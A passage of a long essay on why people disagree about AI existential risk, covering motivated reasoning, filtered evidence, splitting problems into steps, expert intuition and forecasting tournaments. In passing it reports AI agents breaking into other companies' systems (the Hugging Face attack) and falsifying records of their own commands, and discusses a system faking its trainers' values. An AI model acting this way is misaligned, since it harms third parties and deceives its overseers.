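Researchers found a clearer pattern among toxicologists. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Members who worked in industry thought chemicals were less harmful than members in universities and government did. In a short version of the paper, this difference is called an "affiliation bias".

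The industry toxicologists' answers about animal tests resembled Gilovich's double standard. They had somewhat more confidence than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when asked about an animal test that had found evidence of cancer, they tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to humans.

This pattern looks like motivated reasoning, but it could also come from an honest belief that most chemicals are harmless. Someone with that belief would doubt a test that showed harm, just as an adult would doubt a bathroom scale that showed 20 kilos. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian repeat of the study, found that toxicologists' technical judgements also varied with their gender and worldview. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before they took their jobs.

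Elliott and colleagues describe the same pattern in the dispute over chemicals that interfere with hormones. Scientists linked to the chemical industry tend to doubt that low doses do much harm, those linked to environmental organisations tend to believe they do, and academics fall in between. Elliott and colleagues list several possible causes: scientists choose employers they are comfortable with, employers choose scientists who suit them, colleagues pick up one another's opinions, and people have an interest in their organisation's success.

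### Why the link can't identify the motive

A survey could find that most of an AI company's staff are unworried about AI either because unworried people chose to work there or because staff became less worried after joining. Suppose half of 200 young researchers are worried about AI, and an AI company and a safety institute have 100 places each. If 70 of the unworried researchers and 30 of the worried ones choose the company, 70% of its staff will be unworried, though nobody has changed their mind. If the researchers are instead assigned at random, so that the company starts with 50 of each, and 20 of its worried recruits then adopt a view that suits their pay, 70% of the staff will again be unworried.

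Even without being paid, people can sort themselves very strongly by their views on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from 89 people at an event about AI risk at Harvard. Their median estimate was around 50% before the event, ten times the median in the large survey of AI researchers, and rose to around 70% afterwards. Participants from universities didn't differ significantly from the rest, so the high estimates seem to reflect who chose to come. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* noticed the same problem there, pointing out that people who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

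A researcher could separate the explanations by asking the same people for their estimates before they take a job and again some years later. Better still, she could assign the roles herself. Don Moore and his colleagues ran such an experiment and, according to Elliott and colleagues, found that people in partisan roles struggle to escape the role's influence even when they try to be impartial. So a job probably can change what people believe, but Ingrid still can't tell how much of the difference between her colleagues and Paul's arose that way.

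### Statements against interest

A person's motives make some of her statements more informative than others. Suppose an AI company's employee would warn the public 20% of the time if the danger were serious and 2% of the time if it weren't. Her warning has a Bayes factor of 10. A campaigner who is paid to warn people might do so 95% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't. His warning has a Bayes factor of only about 1.2, even if he is as honest and clever as she is.

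Reassurance is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Beth told a forum of people worried about AI that she no longer shared their worry, and she gave up a source of meaning to do it. Her change of mind deserves more weight than the same opinion from someone selling AI, though readers thanked her for the post, so she can't have lost very much by writing it.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes the letter's request for American backing of an international project to build the means to "deliberately pace the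 frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as asking for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now.

The letter is a weaker statement against interest than it first appears. A slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' own work and shares, but employees who signed were hardly defying their employers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it himself. In a public statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so.

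The letter also doesn't ask any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all might be better off if everyone stopped. A company in that position could sincerely want a rule that also binds its rivals, and it would lose much less under such a rule than by stopping alone.

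The number of signatures adds less than it seems to, because they are not over a thousand independent judgements. The signatories work in the same few places and had all just heard about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had traced to its own agents a week earlier. It would also matter how many of their colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign. The letter is decent evidence that many people who build these systems think the world may need a way to slow them down. But someone could sign it with an estimate of AI risk as low as Paul's, because being able to stop is useful even if you probably won't need to.

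### Warnings as publicity

Some people think such warnings serve the companies. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed also thought AI companies gain by exaggerating what their systems will do. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and rich companies can follow strict rules more easily than small rivals can.

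Events around the letter offer some support for this reading. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had not signed another open letter that summer, which supported models with publicly available weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Three days after that letter, Anthropic published its own position. Amodei warned of misuse and of authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business, but it might also be a good idea. The company also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

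Publicity is a less convincing motive in the case of the July attack. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the world might have to pace AI development. Such statements invite lawsuits and regulation, which makes them a risky way to advertise. A desire to influence regulation is harder to rule out, because a company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to help write the rules.

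Someone who believes both that calm employees of AI companies are protecting their salaries and that alarmed ones are creating hype can dismiss anything an employee says about AI risk. Nothing an employee says could then count for or against that person's theory. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand what an honest employee would do differently. For example, an honest employee might ask their own company to slow down whether or not its rivals do.

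### What accusations do to a discussion

Explaining a view by its holder's motives instead of answering it is Bulverism again, and it also changes the subject. Some of Taylor's readers objected to the word "scam" because it suggests fraud, when most of the people she described were probably sincere. Taylor replied that she didn't know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but he ran a pyramid scheme either way. She had a point about how such schemes work, but her choice of word led people to spend part of the discussion on whether she was being fair to the accused instead of on when powerful AI would arrive.

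The dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in the lining of food cans, followed the same pattern. Regulators in the United States and Europe relied mainly on a few rodent studies done to official laboratory standards, and concluded that people's exposure was safe. Critics distrusted studies that industry had paid for. According to *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, where the studies came from and who was biased "became the central debate". The article points out that many of the tests governments require involve both industry money and government staff, so a ban on scientists with industry ties would exclude many government scientists too. Academics also depend on grants, so excluding everyone with an interest would leave nobody to consult.

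Accusations are especially hard to answer when the accused has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose Ingrid expects powerful AI soon because she thinks two known techniques would work well together. If she explains this, someone may try combining them. If she doesn't, Paul may conclude that she has no argument and is protecting her reputation. One of the replies to Taylor proposed a compromise in which Ingrid could publish her forecast and say roughly how much of it rests on reasons she won't share. Paul could then decide how far to trust her on that part and argue with the rest.

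Motives do affect people, so keeping silent about them isn't a good solution either. Medical journals ask authors to disclose circumstances such as shares, patents and speaking fees, which they can report without admitting to bias. Paul could disclose his chip shares in the same way, and Ingrid could say who pays her and that nearly everyone she works with agrees with her. Elliott and colleagues warn that people may be even less aware of their non-financial interests than of their financial ones. A form like the journals' would have missed the wish for cosmic significance that Beth found in herself.

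## How years of reading can mislead

Suppose Paul sells his shares, Ingrid stops caring whether her work is important, and both now check every paper equally hard. Their reading could still mislead them, because they don't control what other people write. Filtered evidence is evidence or arguments that reach a person through a process that favors one side. Readers can do the filtering themselves, but it can also happen without anyone being biased, because people spend their time on subjects they find plausible.

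### The people who leave

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere complains that a small, clever community has spent years building the case for AI risk, while no community has put the same effort into the case against. He quotes a discussion about why this happened from his forecasting group, Samotsvety. Someone who hears the argument and thinks the risk is at most one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years arguing against it.

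If a believer stopped her on the way out and made her explain her objections, they would probably sound weak and he would have good replies ready, because he has thought about the question for years and she has had only an afternoon. If she also spent years on it, her case might be as strong as his.

Sempere has heard enthusiasts remark that newcomers all have their own "unique snowflake reasons" for rejecting the argument, so believers have to persuade each one separately. If forty newcomers each lose an argument about a different objection, believers see a long run of victories, even though nobody has weighed the forty objections together. Suppose each objection, after the reply, still deserves enough weight to lower the odds of catastrophe by 5%. Forty independent objections would then cut the odds to about an eighth of their original value.

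He also distrusts the social pressure. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of this community lives, often raise their estimates of the risk, and Sempere suspects that leading figures there treat high estimates as the rational ones. After attending a rationality camp, he came to think that taking people out of their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, true or not. The people who moved may also have heard better arguments there, or already been half convinced. Sempere says that his experience of the camp may not generalise, and that he is partly arguing against views he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds.

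He still takes the risk seriously. He puts the chance of doom at around 10%, half Ingrid's estimate and fifty times Paul's, but he thinks estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong.

### Who is left at the last argument

Sempere recommends a blog post by Philip Trammell, "But have they engaged with the arguments?", which explains how such a filter can work without bad faith. People hear a first argument for an unusual claim. If it doesn't convince them, they lose interest, and if it does, they stay for the next one. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its strength and partly on chance.

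Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, each step convinces 70% of the people who hear it, and people stop listening once they reject a step. Out of 100 people, 70 accept the first step, 49 the first two, 34 the first three, 24 the first four and 17 all five. A survey of the 24 people who heard the whole case would find that about 70% believed the claim. If all 100 had heard every step, only 17 would have accepted them all. The believers will also feel very secure, because whichever step a sceptic rejected, most people who heard that step accepted it.

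This makes two survey findings harder to interpret. The least worried experts knew the least about the arguments for worry, and researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave it a higher probability. Good arguments would produce both results, but so would mediocre ones if unconvinced people stopped reading them.

One of Sempere's fellow forecasters suggested checking whether better-informed people tend to move towards one side. If Trammell is right, that check is unreliable, since being persuaded is part of how people become well informed. A better check would be to pay a random sample of people to hear the whole case, or to find those who left partway through. The number who leave is also informative. If each of five steps convinced 95% of listeners, about 77 out of 100 would remain at the end.

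### True theories have defenders too

The forecasters also raised a counterexample. One of them used to argue with creationists, and evolution's defenders, who were right, had a website of prepared answers to every standard objection. Any correct theory that most people dismiss will, at first, have a few committed supporters who know the arguments far better than their critics do. So a one-sided literature doesn't show that a view is false, but it also isn't much evidence that the view is true, because Christian apologists and Marxists have one-sided literatures too.

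Evolution is also supported by fossils and genes, which exist regardless of who takes part in the debate. The case for AI risk has similar evidence for the claims that can be tested, but much less for the rest.

Paul has the same problem in the opposite direction. If his colleagues think AI risk is science fiction, he hears about alarming papers mainly through jokes about them, but he hears about every failed AI product right away. Any colleague who became seriously worried has probably left for an office like Ingrid's. He may know all the standard replies to her arguments without having read the arguments themselves.

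### Ten arguments against two

Suppose somebody starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then reads ten arguments for AI risk and two against. She thinks each is modestly good, with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of its own side. Two of the ten cancel the two against, which leaves eight:

1/9 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 2.85

Odds of 2.85 to 1 are a probability of about 74%. If she had read two arguments for and ten against, she would have ended at 0.4%. The odds in these two cases differ by a factor of more than 650, about five times the gap between Ingrid and Paul. So, in principle, a filter on what people write could produce the whole disagreement between two perfectly fair readers.

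But perhaps she found ten arguments for and two against only because ten people were working on one side and two on the other. If each of them would have produced a respectable argument whether or not the danger was real, she can't learn anything about AI from the count. She needs to know how many arguments against the danger there would be if ten people had looked for them. If there would be ten, she should go back to 10%. If there would be seven, she should be at about 27%. She should stay at 74% only if ten people would have found no more than the two she has read.

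Her figure of 1.5 was a judgement of how strong each argument looked given the replies she had seen, and some of the people who would have written the best replies had left. Who was writing could therefore affect her figure, even though it wouldn't affect whether a mathematical proof was valid.

The multiplication also works only if the arguments are independent. If the ten are really three arguments in different words, the two against cancel two of them and leave one, so her estimate should be 14%.

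### What an insider could add

Some people stay despite their objections, as Katja Grace did. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the holes she saw in an argument she had studied for years. In her version, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and that such systems could take control of the future.

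One of her objections is that "goal-directed" is a vague term. The danger comes from systems that take every opportunity to advance a goal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. But somebody could build a robot out of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and it might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

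Another objection concerns Yudkowsky's claim that human values are "fragile", meaning that leaving just one thing out of an AI system's values, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks nothing like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but systems that learn from examples produce convincing faces and almost never leave it out. She grants that learning from examples wouldn't help if a system only pretended to have the values its trainers wanted.

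For each gap, Grace describes how the world might look if the gap mattered, so later events can count for or against it. In one of these worlds, AI systems make plans and run businesses but "rarely do anything shocking". The attack on Hugging Face is one piece of evidence against that picture.

Grace says she might think some of the gaps can be filled, and that she listed the arguments that had occurred to her rather than reviewing the literature. The list shows that someone inside the field could publish counterarguments. It also suggests that many were still unwritten in 2022. The filter has probably weakened since, because companies that stand to lose from regulation now have good reason to pay for counterarguments, though these won't necessarily be the best ones.

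Years of reading about AI risk can also leave someone with conclusions about machines unlike today's. Sempere notes that many of the arguments he had read were inspired by AIXI, an idealised mathematical reasoner, or by a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program. He isn't sure which of the old worries apply to systems that learn from data. Grace suspects that people remembered the conclusion about fragile values and never rechecked it when such systems arrived. If Ingrid last worked through these arguments at nineteen, she has reason to do so again. Some of the old worries may hold up well, since by 2026 AI agents had falsified records of their own commands.

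### Forgetting what isn't there

People often fail to allow for a filter on what they see, even when they know exactly how it works. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had answered questions to show they understood this rule, and they could earn money for accuracy.

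Suppose the first number is 130, so she guesses "above", and the other five are 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. The computer shows her the three high ones. The four numbers she has seen average 125. But she knows that two are missing and both must be below 100, so she should count each as about 70, which lowers her estimate to 107. In this case that is also the true average.

Enke compared these participants with a control group that had the same information, except that a stand-in value of 70 or 130 appeared on the screen for each hidden number. The participants who had to remember to account for the hidden numbers without this reminder gave estimates that leaned clearly towards their first guess. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected perfectly for the hidden numbers or averaged only the numbers they could see.

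Many people apparently neglected the hidden numbers because they never thought of them, rather than mainly because the arithmetic was hard. When Enke made the visible numbers more awkward to average, more people forgot the hidden ones, although those were just as easy to work out as before. A short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half.

Ingrid can easily give herself such a reminder. Even then, she is worse off than Enke's participants, who could work out that a hidden number would average 70, because she doesn't know how many arguments nobody wrote or how good they would have been.

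Readers also tend to choose material they agree with. Seth Herd's essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a 2009 analysis in which Hart and colleagues pooled studies of people choosing what to read, usually from a list of titles. The odds ratio for choosing congenial over uncongenial material averaged 1.92, or nearly two congenial pieces for each uncongenial one. At that rate, someone who reads twelve articles will read about eight on her own side and four on the other. If each article has a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of its side, her credence in her own side's claim rises from 10% to 36%, even if the list was balanced.

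### Why a detailed story feels likely

One prediction is that an AI company will lose control of one of its systems in 2031. Another is that an AI company racing a rival will switch off a safeguard to meet a deadline, and lose control of one of its systems in 2031. The second can't be more likely than the first, since the first comes true whenever the second does, but it can easily feel more likely because it explains how the company would lose control.

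Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a more detailed story to be more likely. If a scenario has eight details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all eight come true is 17%.

People who have just imagined an event also tend to rate it as more likely, perhaps because it now comes to mind easily. Ingrid has been picturing the end of the world since she was nineteen. Carlsmith, by contrast, struggled to picture a catastrophe, and his colleague could offer him nothing better than "whirling knives". How easily each of them could picture a catastrophe depended little on how likely it was.

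Probability estimates also tend to rise when somebody splits an event into cases, an effect that Tversky studied with Derek Koehler. Paul puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2%. If someone asked him separately about an engineered plague, a war that AI systems start, a sudden takeover, a slow loss of control and anything else, he might say 0.1% for each, which adds up to 0.5%.

The higher figure may be right. Paul may have forgotten some of those routes until he saw the list, and Weinberg distrusted the reactor engineers' estimate for the same reason. The trouble comes from dividing only one outcome into separate cases. Books about AI risk describe many ways to die but often treat survival as whatever remains. Survival also has separate cases: progress might stall, the systems might prove easy to control, or a small accident might frighten governments into acting in time. A reader who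 has spent as long on those cases as on the disasters will probably give survival a higher figure.

### Two lists of conditions

Carlsmith and Nate Soares, another researcher who worries about AI, split the problem up in opposite ways. As Herd summarises it, Carlsmith's 2022 report lists six conditions that must all be met for disaster: people build advanced AI, they let it have dangerous amounts of power, it has the wrong goals, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for them and got the 5% that he later more than doubled.

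In the same year, Soares listed three conditions for success, assuming that somebody soon builds AI at least as capable as people. The state of the world must allow people to use such AI for good, somebody must solve the technical problem of making it do what they want, and the organisations that have it must work well enough internally to use it for good. If any one of these conditions fails, the result is disaster. Soares put the chance of disaster above 90%.

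Suppose a reader knows nothing about AI and answers 50% to every question. On Carlsmith's list, her estimate of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or under 2%. On Soares's, her estimate of success is 0.5³, which makes her estimate of catastrophe 87.5%. The comparison is partly unfair because Soares assumes that the AI gets built, but dropping that step from Carlsmith's list only raises her estimate to about 3%. Almost all of the difference comes from whether the list contains things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or things that must go right to avoid one.

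Both lists are logically valid, and someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either. But people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and over a long list this can change the answer a lot. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 80% give 26%. The number of steps doesn't determine the result, though. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through a chain of eleven claims, any one of which could save us, and still reaches 42% before allowing for anyone else's opinion. That is about 92% per step, compared with about 61% for Carlsmith's 5% over six steps.

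Sempere felt pressure in his circle to accept that Soares had debunked Carlsmith's method. He would rather give some weight both to the possibility that multiplying the probabilities of the steps produces figures that are too low and to the possibility that disaster really does require several separate things to go wrong. Herd reports that he can make the two lists agree with his own estimate only by aiming for agreement. When he simply accepts either list, it pulls his estimate strongly towards that list's end of the scale.

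### Hearing one opinion several times

Ingrid hears opinions as well as arguments, and it is easy to count the same opinion twice. Suppose four colleagues tell her they are worried, but three of them are relying only on what the fourth told them. If she gives each report a Bayes factor of 2, she multiplies her odds by 16 and goes from 10% to 64%. Since there is only one opinion, she should multiply her odds by 2, which would take her to 18%.

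Her mistake would be a common one. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people treated messages as independent when the messages partly repeated the same information.

In a community that respects its experts, the same opinion can be counted many times. Ingrid adjusts her estimate towards her colleagues' and tells them the new figure, they adjust towards hers, and everyone grows more confident because everyone agrees. Herd suggests that people state two figures: a first impression, which is the estimate they reach from the arguments alone, and an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for others' views and their own likely errors. Ingrid's colleagues can then combine first impressions without counting anyone's opinion twice.

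However, it is hard to give an honest first impression, because nobody can set aside years of other people's influence. Sempere asks what people in the AI industry conclude just from working with the newest models, but he doesn't know how to find out, because many of them have already heard from the AI safety community.

### Adding up the distortions

Herd tries to estimate how far all of this could move a person whose evidence, read fairly, would put her at 50%. He gives each stage of her thinking a factor that multiplies the odds. Then he adds a second set for the people she listens to, since they have biases of their own. These are his figures for someone careful to read both sides and for a "typical thinker":

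| Stage | Reads both sides | Typical thinker | Where the typical figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to frame the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | A guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | Hart and colleagues |
| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Studies of political bias |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Studies with mixed results |
| Other people's framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | A guess |
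| Other people's selection | 1.1 | 2.0 | A guess |
| Other people's judging | 1.12 | 1.12 | A guess after reading a few papers |
| Other people's memory | 1.1 | 1.1 | A guess |
| All eight multiplied | 2.86 | 9.01 | |
| After allowing for imperfect correlation | 2.30 | 6.60 | A guess of 0.7 |
| A fair 50% becomes | 69% | 86% | |

The biases may not all push the same way, so Herd keeps only 70% of the amount by which the total exceeds 1, which reduces 9.01 to 6.60. In two further columns, a very careful person moves from 50% to 58% and a motivated person in an echo chamber moves to 97%. He calls his division into types wild guesses and invites readers to put in their own numbers.

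The two selection figures account for most of the typical thinker's total, which falls from 9.0 to about 2.4 without them. After the same adjustment, her 50% becomes only 66%. One of the figures is a guess. For the other, Herd takes Hart and colleagues' measurement of how often people choose congenial reading and uses it as if it were the effect on their beliefs. The true effect depends on how much people read and how strong each article's evidence is. If they read two congenial articles for each uncongenial one, and each article has a Bayes factor of 1.5, reading three articles distorts their odds by a factor of 1.5, and reading twelve distorts them by a factor of 5. Herd also points out that experts already know the main arguments on both sides, so for them selection means choosing which arguments to take seriously, which nobody has measured.

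His figure for judging evidence has a similar problem. People rate congenial evidence about 12% higher, and he assumes that this multiplies the odds by 1.12. He also assumes that each bias carries over in full to the next stage, and that a person's friends lean the same way as she does. If they leaned the opposite way just as strongly, he would have to divide by their factors instead of multiplying. The typical thinker's own four factors multiply to 2.93 and her friends' four to 3.08, so the two sets would almost cancel.

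If Ingrid and Paul are both typical thinkers, and each leans the way the other suspects, the table's corrections would nearly reconcile their estimates. Dividing Ingrid's odds by 6.6 lowers her estimate from 20% to 3.6%, and multiplying Paul's by 6.6 raises his from 0.2% to 1.3%. Without the two selection figures, the estimates move only to about 11% and 0.4%. So whether bias explains their disagreement depends mostly on a guess about selection.

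The 17.42% post shows how much such corrections can change an estimate. A year earlier, its writer had worked through the same eleven claims, reached 37.5%, and thought this far too high. The writer then applied several "Bayes factors" for biases and other things the chain of claims had left out, which lowered the estimate to 3.38%. In 2026 the writer called that method "completely wrong" and moved to 17.42%. Most of the rise came from changing the corrections, not from anything AI systems had done in between.

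## What expertise is worth when there is no feedback

Ingrid and Paul both know far more about AI than most people, and they might hope that this makes up for one-sided reading. Expertise can be very valuable, even when the expert can't explain it. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests come back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't tell researchers how they did it. The researchers had to interview them in detail about particular babies to find the signs they were responding to. Some of the signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

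Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when experts' hunches deserve trust. Gary Klein admired experts and had studied fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he could predict how each would do in combat, and he still felt this after statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no value. They expected to disagree about most things but found that they mostly agreed.

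On their account, skilled intuition is recognition. The expert sees a familiar pattern in the situation, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to define one. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Caring for sick babies and fighting fires usually meet these conditions, but predicting share prices doesn't, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

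The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People feel sure when the things they know fit together, even if they know little and some of it is repetition.

Kahneman and Klein also think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill at some of their tasks and little at others. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell which tasks they lack skill at.

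### Building AI, forecasting it and foreseeing a disaster

An engineer who changes how a model learns can often see within hours or days whether the change helped, and she may do this hundreds of times a year. Those are good conditions for developing judgement, so if she says a training run is about to go wrong but can't explain why, her colleagues should probably listen.

Predicting what AI systems will be able to do next year is harder, but forecasters do find out whether they were right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of volunteers' combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Forecasting like this gives some useful feedback, but only once a year, and by the next round the systems may have changed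 so much that the previous year's lesson no longer applies.

Nobody has practised recognising the signs that come before an AI catastrophe. Feedback could also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. With AI, feedback could instead make a correct warning look mistaken. If Ingrid gives a correct warning and a company fixes the problem, nothing happens, and she looks like someone who worries too easily.

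So neither of them has an expert's intuition about catastrophe, even if it feels that way to them. Paul has had fifteen years of quick, clear feedback about whether software does what its sellers promise. That is a different question from whether AI will cause a catastrophe, though he may feel equally sure about both.

The conditions apply to hunches, but people can also reach conclusions by explicit argument. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in the year 2500, although nobody can practise on it, because they calculate it from laws that they have tested in other ways. If Ingrid has an argument, Paul should look at its steps instead of asking about her track record. But the steps in arguments about AI risk aren't tested laws, so somebody has to judge how likely each one is, and much of that judgement is again a hunch.

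### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting political experts' predictions and comparing them with events. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts, though highly educated and experienced, were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. As a thought experiment, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

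Some questions about AI risk depend on accidents such as who happens to be born. They include who will run the leading companies and whether two governments will trust each other in a crisis. Other questions are technical, such as whether training can reliably give a system the aims its makers want. Nobody knows the answer to that yet, but it doesn't depend on who happens to be born.

Tetlock's finding undermines Paul's estimate of 0.2% as much as Ingrid's 20%. Paul might use it to dismiss people who foresee doom, on the grounds that nobody can foresee such things, but the same reasoning applies to his own low estimate.

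Tetlock later found that a small minority of volunteers in large forecasting tournaments did stay unusually accurate from year to year, and he called them superforecasters. The questions were mostly about geopolitics and economics and typically had answers within two years. The tournaments fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well, because superforecasters made many predictions and soon learned how they turned out.

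There are good reasons to doubt that the skill carries over to AI catastrophe. Most dramatic things don't happen within a year or two, so forecasters who habitually expect little change score well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of fifty independent events whose true chance is 1%. There is about a 60% chance that none of them will happen, in which case her record will look perfect even though every estimate was ten times too low. She might be excellent at judging whether something is 30% or 60% likely and still have no evidence that she can tell 0.2% from 2%, the range in which Paul would need her help.

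### Knowledge as a protection against bias

A well-known experiment by Dan Kahan and his colleagues suggested that experts are more prone to wishful or partisan reasoning than other people. They showed participants a small table of numbers and asked what it meant. Some were told that the table gave the results of a skin cream trial, and others that it showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The obvious reading was wrong, and participants had to compare proportions to get the right answer.

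People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream data more accurately. With the handgun data, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. Kahan called this "motivated numeracy". Numerate people can accept the obvious reading of the data when they like it and use their skill to find what is wrong with it when they don't.

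Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Even the original pattern could come partly from honest expectations, as with the bathroom scale.

A weaker claim, that intelligence doesn't make people notice their own biases, has better support. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested the bias blind spot in 2012 on classic errors such as anchoring. Cleverer people were as likely as others to think themselves less biased than everyone else, and if anything slightly more likely. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. A clever person may make some of these errors less often than others do, but her feeling that she does is poor evidence of it. So Ingrid and Paul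 have no strong reason to think that their knowledge makes their bias worse, or any good reason to think that it excuses them from checking.

### The tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, brought superforecasters and domain experts together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions of the largest dangers facing humanity.

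The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast individually, then revised their forecasts in teams over four stages, writing out their reasons. They could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Because the institute couldn't wait for the answers to questions about years after 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring" for these, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

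Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

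Neither event quite matches what this report means by AI risk. The first is a smaller disaster, and neither includes a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. The AI experts' estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times for 2100, so a good part of the disagreement is about timing. Only about thirty AI experts answered.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to do so for nuclear war and pandemics. This could reflect temperament, as with Ingrid's anxiety, or an honest belief that governments handle dangerous technology badly.

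Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully applying Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that events would embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

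The pattern in the forecasts has another natural explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2040 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not she fears embarrassment. Her mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse, but people often assume that others think as they do, and doing so doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

The format may also have kept participants' views from converging. Former participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, hasty notes, and replies that came so late that they had forgotten their own comments. One had learned a lot from conversations elsewhere but couldn't remember changing his mind in a comment thread.

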